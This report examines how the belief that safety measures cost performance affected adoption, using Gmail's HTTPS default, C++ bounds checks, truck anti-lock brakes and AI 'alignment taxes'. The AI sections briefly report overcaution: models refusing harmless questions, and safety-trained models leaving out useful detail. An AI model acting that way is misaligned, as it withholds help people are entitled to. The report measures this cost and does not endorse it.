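# How the belief that safety costs performance shaped the adoption of safety methods

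## What it means for a safety method to cost performance

In July 2008, Gmail encrypted passwords at login but left the mail itself unencrypted unless a user turned encryption on. The Gmail engineer Rideout (2008) explained in *Making security easier* that this was because encryption "can make your mail slower". Eighteen months later, Google turned it on for everyone.

Engineers have left out or switched off many safety methods, often ones they already had working, because they expected them to make the product slower, weaker or harder to use. This has happened with programming languages, truck brakes, sports equipment and the training of AI systems. Sometimes the engineers were right about the effect on performance, and sometimes they were badly wrong. It can also be hard to tell whether they rejected a method because of this belief or only cited it as a respectable reason for a decision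 they had made on other grounds.

A *performance penalty* is the loss in speed, output, quality or ease of use that comes from adding a safety method to a product. The *believed penalty* is the loss that practitioners expect, and the *measured penalty* is the loss they find when they test the method in real use.

The two are comparable only if they concern the same thing, and in Gmail's case they mostly did not. Rideout worried that encryption would make users wait longer, because their computers have to decrypt everything and encrypted data travels less efficiently. Other engineers worried about the servers. That same month, Matthew Petach predicted that Google would find full-time encryption "challenging and painful" once Gmail had about as many users as Yahoo. Giagnocavo (2008) quoted and answered his message on a mailing list for network operators.

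Encryption turned out to add very little load to servers. *Overclocking SSL* (2010), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, reported that encryption accounted for less than 1% of the processor load on Gmail's front-end machines and less than 2% of network overhead, and that Google had added no machines to handle it. That is strong evidence against Petach's forecast but little evidence against Rideout's, because a user can still wait when the server has spare capacity. Langley's post describes two extra round trips between browser and server for each new secure connection, and considerable work at Google to eliminate them.

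Google studied the delay that encryption caused. Whitten (2009), in *https security for web applications*, announced a trial that would switch small samples of users to encryption and look for regions, networks or computers that performed badly. Whitten added that the expense of offering encryption was not holding Google back. Schillace (2010), in *Default https access for Gmail*, reported that Google had decided to encrypt by default after months of research into the trade-off. Schillace gave no figure for the delay, and users could still turn encryption off to gain speed. So Google may have found the delay negligible, or found it real and accepted it.

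A safety method is *adopted* when ordinary products use it by default, rather than offering it as an option in a settings menu. Gmail had offered encryption since its launch and made the option easier to find in 2008, but it adopted encryption only in January 2010, when it made encryption the default. The rest of the web took longer. According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, accounted for 30–45% of page visits in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, and its share has changed little since. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

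That last step had a drawback too, because the warning annoyed users. Chrome's engineers tested it on a small percentage of users beforehand, and Thompson and colleagues found that the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

### Alignment taxes

AI researchers usually call the performance lost to a safety method an *alignment tax*, or safety tax. The term covers any extra cost of making an AI system behave as intended. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing the term.

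Jan Leike, then leading alignment research at OpenAI, divided the idea into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from about the time ChatGPT appeared. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model. A *development tax* is the effort and money that alignment takes, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to get a trained model to behave well enough to release.

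Leike roughly estimated two of these for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. He guessed that the development tax was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The delay was about nine months the first time, and about three months once the team could reuse its data and code.

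The performance tax is harder to measure, since nobody knows how much a few points on a test matter. Leike converted the loss into computing. If the aligned model needs T% more computing when it answers to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. For example, if the aligned model matches that score only by writing two answers to every question and keeping the better one, it needs twice the computing, so the tax is 100%.

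In Leike's other example, a model needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. The tax is 30%, not the 40% Leike gives, because the model would have written one of the four answers anyway and so writes only three extra. The 40% figure would be right only if the model wrote four more answers after its first. The conversion also fails where extra attempts do not help, as when the model refuses a harmless question every time.

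The size of the tax developers can bear depends on their competition. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for language models sold to other companies, because those customers can easily switch suppliers. Leike's possible example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though Leike conceded that the products differed in other ways. An AI system that does alignment research doesn't face this competition. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

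*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score on the same tests afterwards. This definition excludes money and delay. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both lost ability and the difficulty of building a method into an existing training process, and argues that developers are more likely to use methods that keep both low. The broader definition is better for explaining adoption, because a method that doesn't reduce a model's ability can still be difficult to add to the training process.

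### A rule for when a firm adopts

A simple rule helps to keep the competing explanations apart. It is a device made for this report and comes from none of the literature. A firm adopts a safety method when

believed cost < s × r × L

Here L is the loss from an accident, r is the amount by which the method cuts the accident's probability, and s is the share of the loss that falls on the firm rather than on its customers or strangers. Cost and loss are in the same unit of money and cover the same period.

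Suppose an accident would do 1,000 of damage and a firm would bear a tenth of it (s = 0.1). A method that lowers the accident's probability by two percentage points (r = 0.02) is then worth 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2 to the firm. The firm won't adopt the method if it believes the cost is 5, but will if it knows the true cost is 0.3.

Each of four views about slow adoption picks out a different part of this sum.

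- The believed cost was too high: firms feared 5 when a test would have shown 0.3, which is roughly the story people tell about bounds checks (tests that a program stays inside its own lists), whose average cost across its services Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) put at 0.30%.
- The true cost was high and later fell: firms that feared 5 were right, and adoption had to wait until engineers had brought the cost down.
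- The firm's share of the loss, s, was too small: the method was worth 20 to everyone together but only 2 to the firm that had to pay for it.
- Only methods with a negative cost spread: firms give the safety benefit almost no weight, so a method gets in when it improves the product anyway, as some people argue of training language models on human feedback.

The views can all be partly true, and the example shows how they interact. With r and L as above, a firm that bears more than a quarter of the loss will adopt the method even if it wrongly believes the cost is 5, because its benefit is above 5. A firm that bears less than 1.5% of the loss will refuse even if it knows the true cost is 0.3. Correcting the belief changes the decision only for firms whose share is between these two. Anyone who claims that a mistaken belief held a method back is therefore also claiming, usually without saying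 so, that the firms bore enough of the loss to adopt the method if they had known its true cost.

Gmail shows how hard this can be to settle. When a stranger in a café reads someone's mail, most of the harm falls on the user, not Google, so s was probably small. But Whitten announced the trial in reply to a letter, sent that same day, in which privacy and security experts pressed Google to do better. According to Whitten, Google was already considering the change. Even so, public criticism makes a firm bear more of the loss, and this could explain the decision to encrypt by default about as well as measurement could.

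Firms applying the rule have to guess r and L as well as the cost. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* argues that before an accident, the fear of a faster rival, or of paying for precautions that prove unnecessary, is more vivid than the accident. Some firms never do the calculation. Chrome's engineers approached the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits, and Thompson and colleagues report that many would not have found switching to encryption especially hard, but that it "simply has not received attention."

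### Three ways for the belief to be wrong

A belief that a safety method reduces performance can already be false when someone holds it, and Petach's forecast may have been. Google published its server figures less than two years later, for a service that used no special hardware, which was probably too soon for faster chips to explain the difference. Giagnocavo had also replied immediately that some processors already on sale could handle encryption with almost no loss of performance, with a reservation about the work of opening and closing connections.

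The belief can also have been true once and gone out of date. In *Performance Analysis of TLS Web Servers*, Coarfa, Druschel and Wallach (2002) tested TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic, also known by its older name, SSL. They replayed two sets of requests, one modelled on purchases at Amazon and one from their own department's website, against servers with 500 and 933 megahertz processors. Encryption cut the number of pages a server could deliver by a factor of between 3.4 and 9, so it was correct in 2002 to say that encryption greatly reduced a server's capacity. Langley acknowledged in 2010 that "ten years ago it might have been true". The two results are not directly comparable, because Coarfa and colleagues measured the most a server could deliver and Google measured a share of its machines' ordinary load, but the gap between the results is far too wide for this difference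 to explain.

Finally, the belief may be true of a measure that does not matter. After Google published its figures, F5's *Dispelling the New SSL Myth* objected that longer encryption keys would cut a typical server from 1,500 secure transactions a second to about 300. Even if that is correct, the added load would have been modest for a service like Gmail. If encryption takes less than 1% of a machine's load, making all of it require five times as much computation brings it to less than 5%.

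A poorly chosen measure can hide a safety method's cost as well as exaggerate it. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, point out that the harmless tasks in ordinary tests rarely trigger a language model's safety mechanisms, so a model can keep its full score and still serve people worse. They instead used harmless questions that look dangerous, and measured the cost as how often a judge found a model's answer more helpful without safety training than with it. They approximated the model without safety training by removing the trained model's tendency to refuse. On two of their three question sets, outright refusals explained little of the loss, and more often the safety-trained model answered but left out useful detail.

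### What counts as evidence of a belief

To show that a belief delayed a method, one first has to show that people held it. Statements from the time are the strongest evidence, because the people who wrote them did not yet know how things would turn out. Rideout's post is a good example because it is dated, comes from the team that made the product, and links the expected slowness directly to the choice of default. Later recollections are weaker evidence, because once a method has turned out to have little effect on performance, its opponents have reason to forget their opposition and its supporters have reason to remember more opposition than there was. Langley said in 2010, close to the events, that many people thought encryption took a lot of processor time, but Langley was arguing against those people and did not name them.

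The market for special hardware to speed up encryption also suggests that buyers took the slowdown seriously. Coarfa and colleagues list four vendors.

A source's interests also affect how much weight its claims about cost deserve. F5 sold encryption hardware, and ImperialViolet's *Still not computationally expensive* (2011) told readers to treat F5's objection as marketing. The post also disputed F5's claim that every commercial certificate issuer had already moved to the longer keys. Google had an interest too, since it wanted other sites to encrypt, but its numbers at least described a service it was already running at its own expense. A seller's claim that safety is costly is poor evidence of the actual cost, though it is better evidence of what customers were hearing.

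*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training will "inevitably" cause. The studies it cites did find losses, and found ways to shrink them, but no set of experiments like these could show that the loss is inevitable. The survey's wording shows that some researchers in 2025 took the cost for granted, but it isn't evidence that they were right.

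## The view that the cost was mostly imagined: bounds checks in C and C++

The simplest explanation of slow adoption is that firms feared a slowdown that barely existed. The best example comes from C and C++, two languages that programmers choose when speed matters. Programs in Java, Python, Go and Rust check that they are staying inside a list each time they use it, but most C and C++ programs never have. Google reported in 2024 that adding these bounds checks to the C++ code behind Search, Gmail and YouTube slowed it by an average of 0.30%.

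### Reading past the end of an array

Suppose a program keeps three numbers in an array called `a`, numbered from zero as `a[0]`, `a[1]` and `a[2]`. If the array starts at memory address 1000 and each number takes four bytes, then `a[i]` is at address 1000 + 4 × i. When i is 5, the formula gives 1020, which is outside the array, and the program will read or overwrite whatever is there, such as part of a password.

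Attackers exploit such errors when they can influence i. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that keeps three functions in an array and runs the one whose number the user supplies. A user who supplies a number outside the array can make the program jump to code they choose. Google attributes 40% of the real attacks on memory errors between July 2014 and December 2023 to out-of-bounds accesses.

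A bounds check compares the index i with the length of the array before each access and stops the program if i is too large. The comparison takes very little time, but the check can also slow the program indirectly. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, speed up simple loops by making them handle several elements at once, and a check on every element can prevent that.

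C has no such check partly because a function that is passed an array receives only the address where the array starts, not its length. C++ added containers that record their length, the most familiar of which is `vector`. But programmers normally access an element of a `vector` by writing `v[i]`, which doesn't check the position, rather than `v.at(i)`, which does. This fits a principle that C++ designers still defend. Herb Sutter, a longtime member of the C++ standards committee, puts it as "you don't pay for what you don't use" (Sutter, 2026, *C++26 is done!*).

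### The customers who kept their checks

Compilers had bounds checks before C existed. *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare's Turing Award lecture (1980), describes an ALGOL 60 compiler that the British manufacturer Elliott Brothers delivered in 1963. Every program it compiled checked each array access against both the upper and lower bounds. Many years later, the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch off the checks for speed once a program was in regular use. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often out-of-bounds errors occurred in regular use and how disastrous an undetected one could be.

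Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users still had not learned this lesson in 1980. He added that in any respectable branch of engineering, leaving out such a precaution would long ago have become illegal.

The story is good evidence that people with very slow computers could find the checks worth having. Hoare gives no figure for the slowdown, though, so it may have been large and the customers may have accepted it anyway. They had also used the checks for years and seen them catch errors. A C programmer in 1980 who had never had the checks could only guess at what they would catch and how much time they would take.

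### How the belief kept itself going

Programmers usually overestimated how much bounds checks would slow their programs down. Flater and Guthrie (2013), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote in *A Case Study of Performance Degradation Attributable to Run-Time Bounds Checks* that programmers routinely left out safety checks because they assumed the checks would hurt performance. Yasuda (2025) recalled in *Safety at Scale*, a talk to compiler developers, that Google's engineers had also thought bounds checks "too expensive for production deployment".

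In a November 2024 blog post, Chandler Carruth, a compiler engineer at Google, explained how the belief that bounds checks make programs much slower could last so long. Compiler engineers tuned their compilers on the C++ code that people ran, which had no bounds checks, so the compilers handled checks badly. Adding checks to a C++ program then made it much slower, which seemed to confirm the belief. Programmers therefore kept leaving checks out, and compiler engineers had no reason to improve how their compilers handled checks.

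On this account, the people who ran the trials measured a real slowdown, but they used compilers that nobody had tuned for bounds checks. They took the slowdown to be inherent in the checks, and so underestimated how much further work could reduce it.

Carruth's account is a recollection from the month in which Google published its results, so it carries less weight than statements made before the checks were found to slow programs very little. Some of those earlier statements do support it. Flater and Guthrie described the belief in 2013. Even LLVM's *[RFC] Hardening in libc++*, which proposed adding checks to the C++ library that Google uses, made "unchecked" the default mode on the grounds that it would sacrifice no performance.

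### How the checks became cheap

Yasuda credits several other languages that always check bounds with driving improvements in LLVM, a toolkit that many compilers share. A compiler for a given language translates programs into LLVM's common internal form, and LLVM then speeds them up and turns them into machine instructions. Rust compilers and Google's C++ compiler both use LLVM, so C++ programmers received the improvements without having to ask for them.

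The most useful improvement was removing checks that repeat something the program has already established. For example, a loop that adds up the elements of a vector, starting at position 0, compares the current position with the vector's length before every step. A bounds check inside the loop would repeat that comparison, so a good compiler deletes the check. It can't do this when the position comes from somewhere unpredictable, such as a file or a user, but the check is most useful in those cases.

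Google also used *profile-guided optimization*. Engineers run a program on typical work, record which parts run most often and which way each decision usually goes, and compile the program again using this record. The compiler can then concentrate on the busiest code. Because bounds checks almost never fail, it can also move the instructions for handling a failure well away from that code. Yasuda says this made a big difference, while Google says the overhead stays minimal without it. Neither gives a separate figure for its effect.

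The rest of the saving came from the library. Google's checks are in libc++, LLVM's version of the standard C++ library, and Yasuda praises the speed of Apple's work on them. LLVM's *Hardening Modes* describes a "fast" mode for finished products that includes only security-critical checks whose running time does not grow with the size of the container. When a check fails, a single instruction halts the program without printing an error message. Carruth's circle can explain why compilers improved slowly, but not why nobody had made a small, fast set of checks the norm sooner, since that took no new compiler.

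### Google's rollout, 2022 to 2024

Google turned on the hardened library in its Chrome browser in 2022 but took longer to do so on its servers. According to Yasuda, Google first tried the checks there in late 2022, and only in development builds, the versions that programmers use while writing code. It then enabled them in automated tests, where they exposed hundreds of unnoticed bugs. Next, it enabled them in pre-production systems, where it gave developers time to adapt and measured the effect on speed. It then turned them on in a small set of live services and extended them to the rest over several months. By November 2024, the checks were the default across Google's servers.

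The risk of crashes was another reason to go slowly. Yasuda lists speed and crashes as the two concerns that the team had to address across roughly 100,000 services. A program that reads just past the end of an array often keeps running normally, or fails occasionally for no obvious reason, but with the checks on it stops every time. A forgotten bug of this kind could therefore cause an outage in a service like Gmail, and better compilers would not have removed that risk. Google removed it by finding the bugs first. Yasuda says that on the order of a thousand surfaced at each of the main stages (tests, pre-production and full production).

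The average performance overhead of bounds checks across Google's services was at first 0.35%. Engineers then removed an unnecessary check, which lowered this to 0.30%. At that rate a company needs about three extra machines for every thousand. This is still a lot of machines for a company of Google's size, and Google called it a substantial commitment of computing resources.

In return, the checks uncovered over 1,000 bugs, some more than ten years old, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 each year. Segmentation faults, which are crashes caused by a program accessing memory it isn't allowed to, fell by 30% as programmers fixed the bugs. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google staff attacked the company's systems. Google would have received most of these benefits even if no outsider had attacked it, because the bugs were crashing its services and taking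 up days of its engineers' time. Since Google bore much of this harm itself, learning how much the checks actually slow its programs can change its decision about whether to use them.

A few services could have become much slower even though the average slowdown was 0.30%. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Rebert and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that few did. It reports, in a passage that Sutter quotes, that only five services opted out entirely, because of reliability or performance. In the remaining code, the security team switched off individual checks in only seven places, where the code was correct but the compiler could not verify this. Google reviewed such exceptions, so some teams may have wanted one and been refused. Even so, five is a tiny share of about 100,000 services, and engineers who run a service on a tight budget notice when it slows down.

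### The checks in C++26

In March 2026, the C++ committee finished its technical work on the C++26 standard, which includes a hardened library. *C++26: Standard library hardening* (Dargo, 2026) lists the library's checks. For example, a program must now check for attempts to access `v[5]` in a three-element vector or remove an element from an empty one. The standard does not require these checks for sorting and other algorithms, or for erasing elements through *iterators*, the objects that mark a place in a container and step through it.

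Google has adopted the checks, and Sutter reports that they are also deployed across Apple's platforms, but for most programmers they are still off. The standard lets compiler makers decide how programmers turn them on. LLVM recommends the fast mode for most projects but leaves the checks off by default unless the company that distributes the library changes that. Apple's Xcode 16 offers hardening as a setting, according to the scientific-software site BSSw. Dargo found that, as of May 2026, the GCC compiler and Microsoft's compiler had each implemented part of the new standard's hardening.

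*STL Hardening*, a planning page by Microsoft's engineers, predicts that fewer than 1% of outside users would turn on an optional mode, because "Nobody discovers optional modes." Microsoft nevertheless plans to release the checks switched off while work on the compiler continues, and to switch them on in a later version. The release notes for the tools in Visual Studio 2026, Microsoft's programming environment, list a change that makes the checks faster.

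A mistaken belief about cost was not the only obstacle, since Google's figure should have removed it in 2024. A company that distributes a compiler is in a different position from Google. When a customer's program has a security hole, the customer suffers most of the harm, but when a new version of the compiler slows the program, the customer complains to the compiler maker, a situation Microsoft had already faced once.

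### Microsoft's first attempt

Visual Studio 2005 checked iterators by default, even in release builds, the versions of programs that go to users (Microsoft, *STL: Destructor of Bugs*). A Microsoft employee advised customers to leave the checks on, saying programs normally ran only a little faster without them.

*High Cost of MS "Safe" STL for Release Builds*, a 2008 thread on the mailing list of Boost, a collection of C++ libraries, reports how much the checks slowed programs built with the next version of the compiler. A set of tests that added up numbers took 155 seconds with the checks and 24 without. Tests of one kind of sorting took 186 seconds with the checks and 14 without. Another subscriber replied that a large, old application had become about three times slower, so it ran noticeably worse on a new computer than it had a few years before.

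Other programs barely slowed down. *The Cost of _SECURE_SCL* (Preshing, 2011) found that the checks had little or no effect on most of a set of tests and slowed one that used iterators heavily by about 10%. Microsoft had already given in by then. In June 2009 its engineer Stephan T. Lavavej announced that the checks would be off by default in release builds, adding, "And there was much rejoicing." A subscriber who quoted the announcement in Boost's *Inexplicable speed benefit when using Visual C++ 2010* (2010) was glad that Microsoft had "finally listened".

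Microsoft's experience fits poorly with the view that the cost was imaginary. It shipped bounds checks to everyone, and some customers who measured them found a large cost. If anyone held a false belief, it was the Microsoft employee who thought the effect was normally minor. Hoare's customers, offered the same choice, had kept their checks, but they had never used their programs without them.

Microsoft's design accounts for much of the difference from Google's result. According to the company's later planning page, the old checks changed how containers and iterators were laid out in memory and made programs request extra memory as they ran. Every part of a program, including libraries from other companies, had to use the same setting, or the program could crash. A programmer therefore could not switch off the checks for one slow loop, which is what the subscriber with the slow application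 complained about. Google's checks do not change the layout, mostly ignore iterators, and can be switched off for a single line.

The measured cost of bounds checks also depends heavily on the test. The 2008 test used 2,000 numbers, few enough to stay in the processor's fast cache memory, so the processor rarely had to wait for data and every extra instruction noticeably lengthened the run. Flater and Guthrie's program filled an array of 10 million numbers, too many for the cache, and they compared the fastest unchecked method with the checked `v.at(i)`. The checked loop took just 0.881% longer, even though the compiled code wrote only one number at a time in the checked loop and four at a time in the unchecked one.

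Flater and Guthrie suspected that something other than executing instructions was limiting the speed of both loops, and warned that the gap could grow to a factor of two or more in a program that made better use of the cache. Real programs fall between these two tests, and Google could not have used either one to predict the effect on Gmail.

### Guarding every pointer

Researchers who tried to protect existing C programs faced a harder problem, because C does not store an array's length with the array. Their tools had to record the bounds of everything in memory and keep the record up to date. Szekeres and colleagues reviewed these tools in 2013.

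A tool by Jones and Kelly recorded the bounds of each object in memory and checked every calculation that moved a pointer (a stored memory address), which made programs 11 to 12 times slower. Baggy Bounds Checking saved time by padding every object to a power-of-two size, so that a compact record was enough to find its bounds. Its average overhead was 60%. SoftBound kept the bounds of every pointer in a separate table and checked the table whenever the program used a pointer, at an average overhead of 67%. Adding temporal safety, which stops a program from using memory it has already released, raised the overhead to 116%.

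Szekeres and colleagues concluded that protections with an overhead above roughly 10% do not tend to gain wide adoption, and people have used this as a rule of thumb. These are some of the cases they compared:

| Protection | What it does | Average overhead | Highest overhead | In use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cookies | Reveals when an overflow has overwritten a function's return address | 0% | 5% | Yes |
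| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of return addresses | 5% | 12% | No |
| Write Integrity Testing | Limits which objects each instruction may write to | 10% | 25% | No |
| Full address randomization, 32-bit | Puts the whole program at unpredictable addresses | 10% | 26% | No |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | Checks the bounds of objects | 60% | 127% | No |
| SoftBound | Checks the bounds of every pointer | 67% | 150% | No |

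The cases fit the rule, but they don't show that the limit is 10%. The only one of these protections in use had an average overhead of about zero, and a shadow stack with 5% overhead was not in use, so a limit of 1% would fit just as well.

Compatibility problems also helped keep these tools out of products. Szekeres and colleagues blame the failure of Write Integrity Testing mainly on compatibility, since it raised false alarms when a protected program used an unprotected library. SoftBound had similar trouble. Szekeres and colleagues took their overhead figures from the tools' developers, who used different machines and sometimes different test programs, so the figures are only rough estimates.

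Compatibility is still a problem. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) tested Checked C, an extension of C that lets programmers state the bounds of their pointers. Checked C took 14.2 seconds on one task, against 4.7 for a modern compiler, but was faster on another, at 21.5 seconds against 25.1. It failed to compile or run on two others, and the paper names compatibility, rather than speed, as Checked C's main limitation.

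Google's 0.30% overhead does not contradict the 2013 figures, because the hardened library checks much less. It checks containers such as `vector`, which already store their length. If a function receives a bare pointer `p` and reads `p[i]`, the library does not check that access. Google's C++ code contains roughly ten million pointer declarations, and Yasuda describes work to convert such code, with automated help, to containers that can check their own bounds. The conversion takes engineering time instead of computing time, and the 0.30% does not include that engineering time.

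Protecting all of a C program's memory still slows it considerably. *AEGIS* (2025), a tool that runs C programs through a memory-safe form of WebAssembly, had an average overhead of 67% on a set of numerical programs. SoftBound's average was also 67%, but the two tests are not comparable.

Even simple checks can still slow some code substantially, so a programmer who says today that bounds checks would make a particular inner loop much slower may well be right. *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance* (2026) compared ordinary Rust programs with the same programs compiled without run-time checks. By its figures, bounds checks made one version of merge sort about 37% slower and matrix multiplication 11–22% slower, depending on the processor. For binary search and two ways of searching a network, they made less than 10% difference.

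### False when held, or out of date?

The fear that checking every pointer would slow programs substantially was correct in 2013 and still is. Microsoft's customers were also right in 2008 that the checks available to them slowed their programs. Google's belief that checking containers would slow its live services too much was wrong by 2024 at the latest, and probably by 2022, when Chrome turned the checks on.

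It is much harder to say when that last belief became wrong. Flater and Guthrie's result suggests that for some code it was wrong by 2013, with an ordinary compiler and no profile-guided optimization, but a test of one simple loop can't show how Google's services would have performed. Most likely, programmers had good evidence that some designs were slow, such as Microsoft's old library and the tools that guarded every pointer, and applied it to all bounds checks, which was a mistake from the start. Carruth's point about untuned compilers explains why a faster design might also have disappointed them if they had tried it.

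Engineers could test whether the overhead was always low or fell as compilers improved by compiling the same services with today's hardened library and a version of LLVM from about 2013. If the overhead were 5%, the belief would have been roughly true in 2013, and later compilers would explain most of the drop. If it were 0.5%, Google could have adopted its checks a decade earlier. Neither Google nor Yasuda reports such a test.

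## The view that the cost was real until engineers removed it: anti-lock brakes on trucks

Some safety methods do make a product worse at first. People who reject such a method are judging it correctly, and on this view they will adopt it once engineers have fixed it. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) on American heavy trucks look like a clear case. From March 1975, a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in effect required ABS on new trucks. Many of the devices failed, and in 1978 a court struck down the key parts of the rule. NHTSA required ABS again in 1995, when a much better device was available, and that requirement lasted.

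### What happens when a wheel locks

When a driver brakes, the tires turn more slowly than they would if they were rolling freely. *Wheel slip* is this difference as a percentage. If a truck is travelling at 60 mph but its tires are turning at the rate for 48 mph, the slip is 20%. At 100% slip, the wheel has locked, so it has stopped turning and the tire is sliding along the road.

According to the appendix to NHTSA's second ABS rule, *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995), a tire brakes hardest at about 10–20% slip and somewhat less hard when it locks. Locking reduces the tire's sideways grip much more than its braking. A tire can produce only a limited amount of friction, and when it slides, all of that friction acts against the direction of travel, whichever way the wheel is pointing, so turning the steering wheel does almost nothing.

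The appendix gives an example of a truck braking in a bend. Before braking, the sideways force on the front tires is 55% of the weight they carry, and on the rear tires it is 45%. The driver then brakes so hard that the rear wheels lock, while the front wheels stay at 20% slip. The sideways force falls to 25% at the front and 3% at the rear. The rear can no longer resist the turning force from the front, so the truck spins.

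When a tractor-trailer's wheels lock, the effect depends on which ones. If the front wheels lock, the driver can't steer and the truck goes straight. If the trailer's wheels lock, the trailer swings outward, sometimes slowly enough for the driver to recover. If the tractor's rear wheels lock, the tractor (the front unit, with the engine and cab) folds against its trailer. This is called jackknifing, and it usually happens too fast for the driver to stop.

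Trucks lock their wheels more easily than cars do. Their brakes have to be strong enough for a full load, and a loaded truck can weigh over three times as much as an empty one. On an empty truck, even moderate pressure on the pedal can lock some of the wheels.

### How ABS works

ABS keeps the slip within a useful range by repeating a short cycle. A sensor measures how fast a wheel is turning, and a computer uses the reading to calculate the slip. If the slip is too high, the computer signals a valve to let air out of the brake. Once the wheel speeds up and the slip falls, the computer signals the valve to restore the pressure, though never above the level the driver has set with the pedal.

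This is harder on a truck than on a car, because most heavy trucks use compressed air to work their brakes. Up to several tenths of a second can pass between the computer's signal and the change in pressure at the brake, compared with less than a tenth in a car's hydraulic system. A truck at 60 mph travels about 26 feet in three tenths of a second.

Because ABS can release the brakes, it can also release them at the wrong time. In several well-publicized incidents in the 1970s, radio interference made it release air repeatedly while the driver was trying to stop.

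### Standard 121

NHTSA's first rule, Standard 121, required a truck to stop from 60 mph within a set distance, without leaving a 12-foot lane and without locking any wheel for more than a moment. The rule did not explicitly require ABS, and NHTSA denied that it amounted to such a requirement. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals concluded in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) that in practice it did.

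The permitted stopping distance was also far shorter than large trucks had needed before, so manufacturers had to fit much stronger front brakes. International Harvester told NHTSA that it had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. If the ABS failed, the stronger brakes could lock the front wheels or pull the truck to one side.

NHTSA relaxed the distance again and again as problems appeared. The court's history of the standard gives these figures:

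| Date | Permitted stopping distance from 60 mph | NHTSA's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| June 1970 (proposal) | 217 feet | |
| February 1971 | 245 feet | To reflect the grip of the test surface more accurately |
| May 1974 | 258 feet | To allow for variation between mass-produced trucks |
| 1975 | 277 feet | To let manufacturers weaken the front brakes, in case the ABS failed |
| March 1976 | 293 feet | To correct poor handling in some of the new trucks |

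The increases after March 1975 came too late for trucks already built with very strong brakes. Land Line's *Do we really need a mandate for automatic emergency braking?* recounts the experience of Mason-Dixon Lines, a carrier that bought more than 200 new trucks with ABS. Its drivers told the *New York Times* in September 1975 that some trucks pulled hard to one side and then veered to the other, sometimes crossing whole lanes. This is the behavior to expect from strong, badly balanced front brakes, and better ABS electronics alone might not have fixed it.

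### How often the devices failed

Truck operators and manufacturers found very high failure rates in anti-lock devices. Consolidated Freightways, one of the largest American carriers, told NHTSA in October 1975 that 65% of the devices in a spot check of its trailers had malfunctioned. General Motors had found 59% not working in its own check. In a second survey, in March 1976, Consolidated Freightways found faulty anti-lock devices on 48% of trailers.

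These percentages are poor estimates of the national failure rate. The court called the number of vehicles they were based on "quite small", and General Motors reported its figure in April 1974, almost a year before the rule took effect for trucks. The companies also had an interest in the outcome, since ABS added $1,200 to $1,500 to the price of each truck. NHTSA had said in 1974 that the devices failed about as often as other truck equipment and that nobody had traced a highway accident to them.

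But evidence from parties with less at stake also points to a real problem. By late 1975, NHTSA had received reports of eight safety defects in the new braking systems, and recalls were under way. The agency suspended the standard for buses for a year because their ABS behaved erratically. Some warning lights stayed dark when the ABS had failed, while others flashed constantly, and some drivers or fleet managers disconnected the flashing lights.

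The bus company Greyhound disconnected the ABS on its new vehicles when they arrived. It had already paid for the devices, so disconnecting them may have saved some maintenance but could not recover their price. The decision is therefore much better evidence of real distrust than a complaint about cost would be. *Chaos in USA*, a report in the British trade publication Commercial Motor, reports that a court suspended the standard on January 16, 1976, and that manufacturers immediately began building trucks without ABS, until the Supreme Court reinstated the standard on January 29. The manufacturers may have feared the device or just wanted to sell cheaper trucks, so their motive is less clear than Greyhound's.

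Hayes and Megginson (1978), in *Electronic braking system*, attributed the opposition mainly to misunderstanding and hostility towards government regulation. That hostility probably played a part, but it can't explain the recalls.

Truckers' distrust of ABS was thus better founded than programmers' distrust of bounds checks, because truckers were complaining about devices on their own vehicles. They also feared a different kind of penalty, that ABS would make accidents more likely. If a method does that, then r, the cut in the probability of an accident in the rule for adoption, is negative, and a firm should refuse the method even if it is free.

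For the trucks of 1975 as a group, r was probably small, though nobody showed that it was negative. *Fleet Accident Evaluation of FMVSS 121* (Campbell and Carsten, 1981) studied the accident records of trucking fleets and found no evidence that trucks built to Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 121 were substantially safer.

### PACCAR v. NHTSA

The truck manufacturer PACCAR, the American Trucking Associations and a group representing companies that finish partly built trucks challenged the standard in court. They argued that there was no proven need for it, that it cost too much and that existing technology could not meet it. They also said that a new truck whose ABS failed could be more dangerous in a sudden stop than an older truck, because the new truck had stronger brakes.

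The Ninth Circuit rejected the first argument. It held that NHTSA was justified in requiring better brakes and greater stability, and noted that nobody disputed that ABS would make roads safer once perfected. But it found that NHTSA had put the standard into effect before it was reasonable or practicable.

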